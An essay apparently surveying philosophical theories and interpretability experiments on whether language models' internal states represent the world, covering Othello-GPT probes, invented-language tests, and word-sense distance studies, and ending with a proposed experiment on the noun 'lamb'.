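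Text carries information about the world because people write about what they have seen and done. We also rely on such indirect links, since most of us know about quarks only from books. To argue that a model's internal states are selected for their relation to the world, Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal chiefly to post-training. When developers reward accurate answers, they favour internal states that help to produce them, and whether an answer is accurate depends on the world. They argue more tentatively that prediction alone can sometimes be enough, for instance when a network trained on the moves of a board game has to keep track of the board. A model does not need cameras or a robot body to represent the world. Nor are these sufficient, because a network that receives images may have learned only about patterns of pixels.

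Theories of this kind have long had trouble with determinacy. The frog's state might be about flies, food or small dark moving things, since all three were usually present together. Post-training raises a similar question, because human raters reward answers they believe to be true. Suppose the raters are right about 95 out of 100 questions. A network that tracks the facts will be rewarded for 95 answers, while one that tracks the raters' beliefs will be rewarded for all 100. Training would then favour states about what raters believe. The problem is smaller when developers reward a network for code that runs correctly, because that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

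Others object that the requirements are too easy to meet. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 blog post about the paper, one reader wrote that engineers also select the internal states of an ordinary industrial controller because those states guide successful behaviour. Another noted that a thermometer's reading correlates with temperature though the thermometer understands nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière can agree that the thermometer understands nothing, since they say that a system may have states with content without having a mind. The controller objection is harder to answer, because they must either accept that the controller also has states with content or explain what else is required.

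### Structural correspondence

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks whether a network's internal states could represent the world roughly as a map represents a city. A structural correspondence exists when we can pair these states with things in the world so that relations among the states match relations among the things.

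Such correspondences are easy to find. We can pair any four states of a network with any four cities, and call two states "linked" when a railway joins their cities. The states then have the structure of the railway map, simply because of how we defined "linked". Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence: its processing must be sensitive to the relation among its states, and its success must depend on how well that relation matches the world. If the neurons in someone's brain differed slightly in colour, in a pattern that matched something outside, their colours would still represent nothing, because nothing in the brain responds to them.

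What counts as success for a language model depends on its training. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. A base model that continued "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would still succeed, since people would go on writing that, but an assistant trained to answer truthfully would fail if it gave the same answer. A base model might still use a correspondence with real geography to make its predictions. For example, to imitate a writer who is bad at geography, it could start from the true capital and pick a different city.

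The main objection is that patterns in text correspond to patterns in the world. If a network's states for countries and cities are arranged like the real places, the network may be relying only on how often the names occur together. Williams accepts that this is a serious rival explanation and suggests testing it on cases where the patterns in text differ from those in the world. For example, people may well mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. Researchers could shift the network's internal arrangement towards the facts or towards the statistics of the text and see which improves its performance more.

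### Five verdicts on one answer

Suppose an assistant answers "Warsaw" when someone asks for the capital of Poland. The theories give different verdicts on the content claim and the output claim:

| Source of meaning | Is an internal state about Warsaw? | Does the answer mean something? |
|---|---|---|
| Communicative intent | Not through training on text alone, but post-training may help | Only in that a reader can make sense of it |
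| Conceptual role | In part, if the states are related as human concepts are | To the same extent |
| Causal history of words | The theory doesn't say | Yes, if training continues people's use of the name |
| Function acquired in training | Yes, if training selected the state for carrying information about Warsaw | Yes, if such a state produced it |
| Structural correspondence | Yes, if the network exploits a match with real geography and not just with text | The theory doesn't say |

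These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the theories don't all explain the same thing. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) defends pluralism, the view that several mechanisms can fix meaning. The word "Warsaw" in a model's output might refer to the city because of the word's history, while the internal state that produced it has content because of its function, or has none. But pluralism doesn't settle Coelho Mollo and Millière's dispute with someone who thinks content requires a mind, since they disagree about the same internal states.

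Even if a network's states have content, a scientific model's success would not show what they are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a possibility much like Boge's, that the features a network tracks do not match human concepts. A linguist might then label a state "plural subject" and use it to predict verbs very well, even though the state represented something else.

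## What evidence is there that internal states carry meaning?

Theories of content disagree about what makes an internal state represent something, but many of them share requirements that researchers can test. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three: a pattern of activity in a network represents a property of the input if the pattern carries information about the property, the network uses that information in its task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. Harding regards these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a definition.

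### Information, use and error

Information here means the mutual information between a state R and a property Z:

I(R; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | R)

If half the subjects in a set of sentences are plural, H(Z) is 1 bit. If R indicates the right number nine times in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so R carries about 0.53 bits. The first criterion is easy to meet, because any value above zero is enough.

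Information also gives no basis for calling a state mistaken. *Use and usability* (2026) shows this with the example of a person wearing prisms over her eyes, who may reach left for an object on her right. Her visual states still depend on what is in front of her as reliably as anyone else's, so they carry just as much information.

Harding illustrates error with a version of BERT, trained to judge grammar, that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". BERT may have taken "waltzes" for a verb. To check, a researcher can find the pattern that indicates the word's part of speech, change it from verb to noun and see whether BERT now accepts the sentence. To test whether BERT uses information about parts of speech, the researcher removes it and sees whether BERT gets worse at judging grammar.

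Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets similar conditions for information and use but drops the misrepresentation criterion. A map of Toronto might show the highways correctly and everything else wrongly. A driver who keeps to the highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map, while a driver who holds a perfect map upside down will get lost. Yetman rightly concludes that accuracy and inaccuracy do not explain success and failure by themselves, but this is no reason to drop the criterion. The side streets on the bad map are errors only because the map represents them, so the example assumes that representations can be wrong.

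### Representation or table look-up?

Yetman mainly argues against the view that language models only retrieve memorised answers. A look-up table should fail on new inputs. For example, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12, which someone who can multiply would work out.

Yetman cites a 2022 experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a GPT model sixty examples pairing a colour's numerical code with its name, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the examples paired codes and names at random. When they rotated the whole colour space, so that the names went with the wrong codes but neighbouring colours remained neighbours, the model scored 36%.

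The rotated pairs are unlikely to have been in any training text, so memory is a poor explanation. The result is good evidence that the network has learned how colours are arranged. But the network did just as well when "orange" was paired with the code for another colour. Its success did not depend on connecting the word with orange things, so the experiment is not evidence of reference.

Someone who thinks networks only look up stored answers could say that they retrieve approximate matches. Yetman describes a translation program that groups English words by their pairs of letters. It would put "kitty" with "kitten" and offer the French "chaton", even though it had not processed "kitty" before. Yetman replies that such groupings are themselves learned representations of the input. This reply succeeds only by using a weak standard for representation, since a state that groups words by spelling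 hardly represents their meaning. Yetman does not claim that it does, and leaves open whether language models represent the world or only features of text.

Yetman also doesn't think that success with new inputs proves that a system has representations. Systems that behave alike may work differently, as the two networks for "not" do, so we have to look inside them.

### A board inside a network

The best-known search for meaning in a network's internal states uses the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) wrote games out as lists of squares and trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next square. They did not give it the board, the rules or the colours of the discs.

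After training on 20 million random legal games of Othello, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues then trained another copy without any game that opened on square C5, a quarter of all possible games. On a test that included such games, this copy's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time, so it was not simply repeating memorised games.

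To see whether the network's vectors encoded the board, they trained probes to predict from them whether each square was empty, black or white. A probe with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% of squares at the network's best layer. The same kind of probe misclassified at least 25% when they applied it to an untrained network.

Li and colleagues then altered the vectors until the probe's output showed a different state for one square, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. In 1,000 positions that could occur in play, the network made an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Without the alteration, its predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors when compared with the same legal moves. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The network cannot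 have seen these positions in training, so this is strong evidence that it computes legal moves from something like a board. The result also meets Harding's third criterion, because the altered vectors misrepresent the game in the network's input and its predictions follow the altered board.

Simple linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares, and *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player who is about to move, rather than whether it is black. Let m be +1 if the disc is the mover's and −1 if it is the opponent's, and let p be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. If black counts as +1 and white as −1, the colour is

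c = m × p

A linear probe can add m and p but cannot multiply them, so it cannot recover the colour, though it can still tell empty squares from occupied ones. When the researchers probed for "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, linear probes worked, and simple vector arithmetic could change the network's moves. This is a mild case of Boge's worry that networks may use categories other than ours, because people already had the concept and the first researchers had not thought to look for it.

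Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method. This result answers the objection that the probes might have learned the board from their labelled examples. The models' board features were also very similar to one another.

### A bag of heuristics

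*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a research post from 2024, argues that Othello-GPT computes the state of the board from many separate rules, each of which covers a small part of it. One rule is roughly that if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule fails when B4 or C4 belongs to the mover, and later layers have to correct the error.

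The post also describes 610 units that almost perfectly detect patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. Units of this kind in three of the middle layers cover about three quarters of the 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal in Othello. Switching off such a unit in the middle layers lowers the probability of its move by only about 1.5% on average, so the network does not depend heavily on any one unit.

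These findings are less damaging than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests, because the rules compute and use a board state rather than replace it. One reader of the post replied that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also looks like a long series of local checks when it runs. Another pointed out that the obvious way to update the board takes up to sixty sequential steps, while the network has only eight layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) takes the middle position that the network has an internal board that explains only part of its behaviour.

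Later work also narrows the claim about what the network represents. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* took networks that already played legal Othello and gave them small new tasks that depended on the board, such as saying which colour had more discs. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. When trained to report the whole board, they often got some squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

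This is compatible with the probes' accuracy. If a probe is wrong about 1.7% of squares and its errors are independent, the chance of getting all 64 right is 0.983⁶⁴, or about a third. A board decoded with this accuracy can be good enough for finding legal moves but not for counting discs. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Othello-GPT represents those features of the board that matter for the next move, but not the broader claim that it represents the board.

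Othello-GPT provides clear evidence of structure and use, but the game is a poor test of reference to the world. The list of moves determines the board, so a network can get every square right by transforming its text correctly. The randomly generated games had no physical board. Ordinary text is different, since "The keys are on the table" does not determine where the keys are.

### Invented languages and real ones

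Nobody can write down the correct internal state for natural language in advance, as one can for a board. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour instead. They described invented languages to five models in plain English, without examples, and designed the rules so that a correct answer would look very unlike ordinary text. A model that relied only on which words and letters usually go together should fail.

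In one test they listed pairs of letters that are rare in English. They told the model either to write an ordinary story anyway or to treat the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and write a story in that. A further group of prompts asked for a story without mentioning the pairs. Zimmerman and colleagues collected fifty answers per model for each version and measured what share of all letter pairs came from the list. These are the medians for four of the models:

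| Model | Pairs not mentioned | Pairs mentioned, ordinary story | Pairs to be used as a language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama, base model | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

For the first three models, including the pairs in the prompt made little difference, but instructing the models to use them made a very large one. So the models respond to the role the pairs play in the instructions. This is good evidence against the crude theory that a model repeats whatever is in its prompt. But the test only counts letters, so a page of meaningless syllables made from the right pairs would score as well as a story.

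In another task, which bears more directly on meaning, the models had to add a second verb to each verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". When the instructions also said that the second verb should be unrelated to the first, all five models chose pairs of verbs that were less similar in meaning. A model can hardly follow this instruction without some way of telling related verbs from unrelated ones. In the translation tasks, some models produced exactly the right answer, even when it shared no letters with the prompt.

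Zimmerman and colleagues infer that the models form abstractions based on the meaning of the instructions, though not that they understand as people do. The evidence makes such abstractions likely but does not identify the internal states responsible. On the letter test, Llama's answers did not differ reliably between the two prompts that listed the pairs. This could mean that the ability depends on post-training, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure. None of the tests concerns reference, because the answers only have to fit the rules.

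For real languages, researchers can ask whether a network uses the same internal states for several of them. In 2025 Fierro and colleagues followed, layer by layer, how networks recall facts in different languages. They found that one stage of the process transfers across languages while the other is specific to each, according to *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026).

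If a state has the same function for "Warsaw" and the French "Varsovie", it cannot stand for either word in particular, so Ruyant's argument that a chatbot's "planet" stands for an English word would not apply to it. But English and French writers describe the same cities in similar ways, so a network could arrive at a shared state by matching patterns of usage. Transfer between languages is evidence that the network has a structure that doesn't depend on spelling and uses it to recall facts. It does not show whether the state is about the city or about what people write in both languages.

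### Distances between senses

Words with several senses allow a similar test within one language, because the spelling stays the same while the meaning changes. Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020), in *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge*, asked 105 students to arrange the senses of words on a screen, with related senses close together. They used 32 words in all, and for each sense they averaged the vectors that BERT produced for the word in real sentences, then measured the distances between the averages. These distances had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the students' arrangements, compared with 0.06 for random arrangements. Unrelated senses, such as "bat" the animal and "bat" the sports equipment, were also further apart in BERT than related ones, such as "chicken" the animal and "chicken" the meat.

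*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) compared the Pythia models with people's ratings of how related two uses of a word are, in pairs of sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". The ratings came from *RAW-C*, a collection by Trott and Bergen (2021). Distances between the model's internal states for the word accounted for 15% of the variation in the ratings in the smallest model, which had 14 million weights, 52% in a model with 410 million, and 60% in the best, which had 6.9 billion. The human level was 64%. The models' figures are slightly too high, because Rivière and Trott chose the layer that fitted the ratings best.

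The rival explanation is that the vectors reflect which words tend to occur together. "Marinated" occurs near words about food, so the network may move the vector for "lamb" towards the vectors for those words. Conceptual role theorists can accept this and still count the distances between vectors as evidence about meaning, but anyone who thinks meaning requires reference would count them as evidence only about usage.

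They also provide little evidence about what the network uses. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that a distance between two states represents something only if some operation in the network uses it. Attention does compare vectors, but only within one text. The network processes "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb" separately, so it never measures the distance between them. Rivière and Trott do measure it, so it can represent relatedness for them even if it does not for the network. The network may instead use the position of each vector, if its later layers respond differently to different positions.

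Rivière and Trott disabled attention heads that link "lamb" to the word before it. The distances between vectors then matched human judgements less well, especially in the smallest model. This shows how the network produces the difference between the two vectors, but not how it uses that difference.

The distance between two vectors can even be a misleading guide to how much the model's predictions differ. Scott and colleagues studied three models and found that the vectors for a word's different senses were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved closer again towards the end, but the predictions of the next word differed most in the last layers. Vectors that are close together can still produce very different predictions. Suppose the vectors for two senses are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98, so they look nearly identical. But if the log odds of one next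 word against another are three times the second entry, the odds are about 20 to 1 in favour of the first word for one sense and 20 to 1 against it for the other.

Scott and colleagues also swapped the vectors between contexts and found that late vectors determine the predictions. This is inevitable in the last layer, because the network calculates the probabilities of the next token directly from that layer's vector. One of their sentence pairs, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", is also unsuitable for this test. The sentences differ only after "bank", so a left-to-right network has the same vector for that word in both, and swapping it cannot change anything. A good test needs the deciding word to come before the ambiguous word, and the prediction to come some way after the ambiguous word.

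### A claim about "lamb"

With these requirements, we can turn "the model represents meaning" into a claim that an experiment could refute. Take English nouns that name both an animal and its meat. A researcher averages a network's vectors for many meat uses and for many animal uses. If d is the first average minus the second and c is the point midway between them, each new vector h gets the score

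s = d · (h − c)

The score is positive on the meat side and negative on the animal side. The researcher then writes out a construal:

| Part of the claim | What it says |
|---|---|
| What stands for what | The score halfway through Pythia's 410-million-weight model stands for whether the noun means the meat or the animal |
| Scope | Nouns such as "lamb" and "chicken", when the deciding word comes first |
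| Left out | What lambs look like, who is speaking, and anything later in the sentence |
| Distorted | Each use gets a place on a single line, although "slaughtered lamb" may be partly both |
| Accuracy required | The correct side for 95% of uses, with nouns and deciding words that did not help to define the score |
| How the network uses it | The score affects which words come later |

A claim that an internal state carries meaning should specify the layer. In this model, Rivière and Trott got the best match with human judgements from the last layer. But a token's state in one layer can affect the prediction after a later token only through attention in a later layer, and no layer follows the last. The last layer is therefore useless for explaining how "lamb" affects the rest of the sentence, even though it is the best one for measuring relatedness.

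To test for use, the researcher gives the network "The friendly lamb was" and changes the score at "lamb" to the value it has in "The marinated lamb was", leaving the rest of the vector alone. Let L be the log odds of "delicious" against "asleep" as the next word. The size of the effect is

(L after the change − L for "friendly") / (L for "marinated" − L for "friendly")

Suppose L is −3 for "friendly" and +3 for "marinated". If the change raises L from −3 to 1.5, it covers 4.5 of the 6 points between them, an effect of 75%. The researcher might require an average effect of at least 50% for new nouns, and less than 10% when she changes the vector by the same amount in a random direction.

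If the score at "lamb" is accurate but changing it has almost no effect on the output, the network does not use the score. It may be using "friendly" directly. A linguist could still use the score to sort sentences, but it would not represent the sense for the network. If the same change also makes the network continue "The friendly doctor was" with "delicious", the score represents something broader, such as talk about food.

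The researcher can also look for errors. Suppose that in "The butcher's pet lamb was", the word "butcher" moves the score to the meat side, and the network continues with "delicious". If moving the score to the animal side corrects the continuation, the network had misrepresented the sense of "lamb", and this caused its mistake.

Claims of this kind sometimes fail. The claim that a language model represents truth sounded plausible until somebody specified which sentences it had to cover. Yetman describes how Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones by a model's internal activity. The probes were right between 72% and 97% of the time, but on negated versions of the same statements their accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. They had apparently found something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences.

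The claim about "lamb" could pass all these tests without settling whether the state refers to animals and meat, because the researcher checks the score against how English speakers use the noun, not against actual lambs or meat. To find out what the state refers to, she would need the kind of test that Williams proposes, on cases where usage and the facts support different answers.
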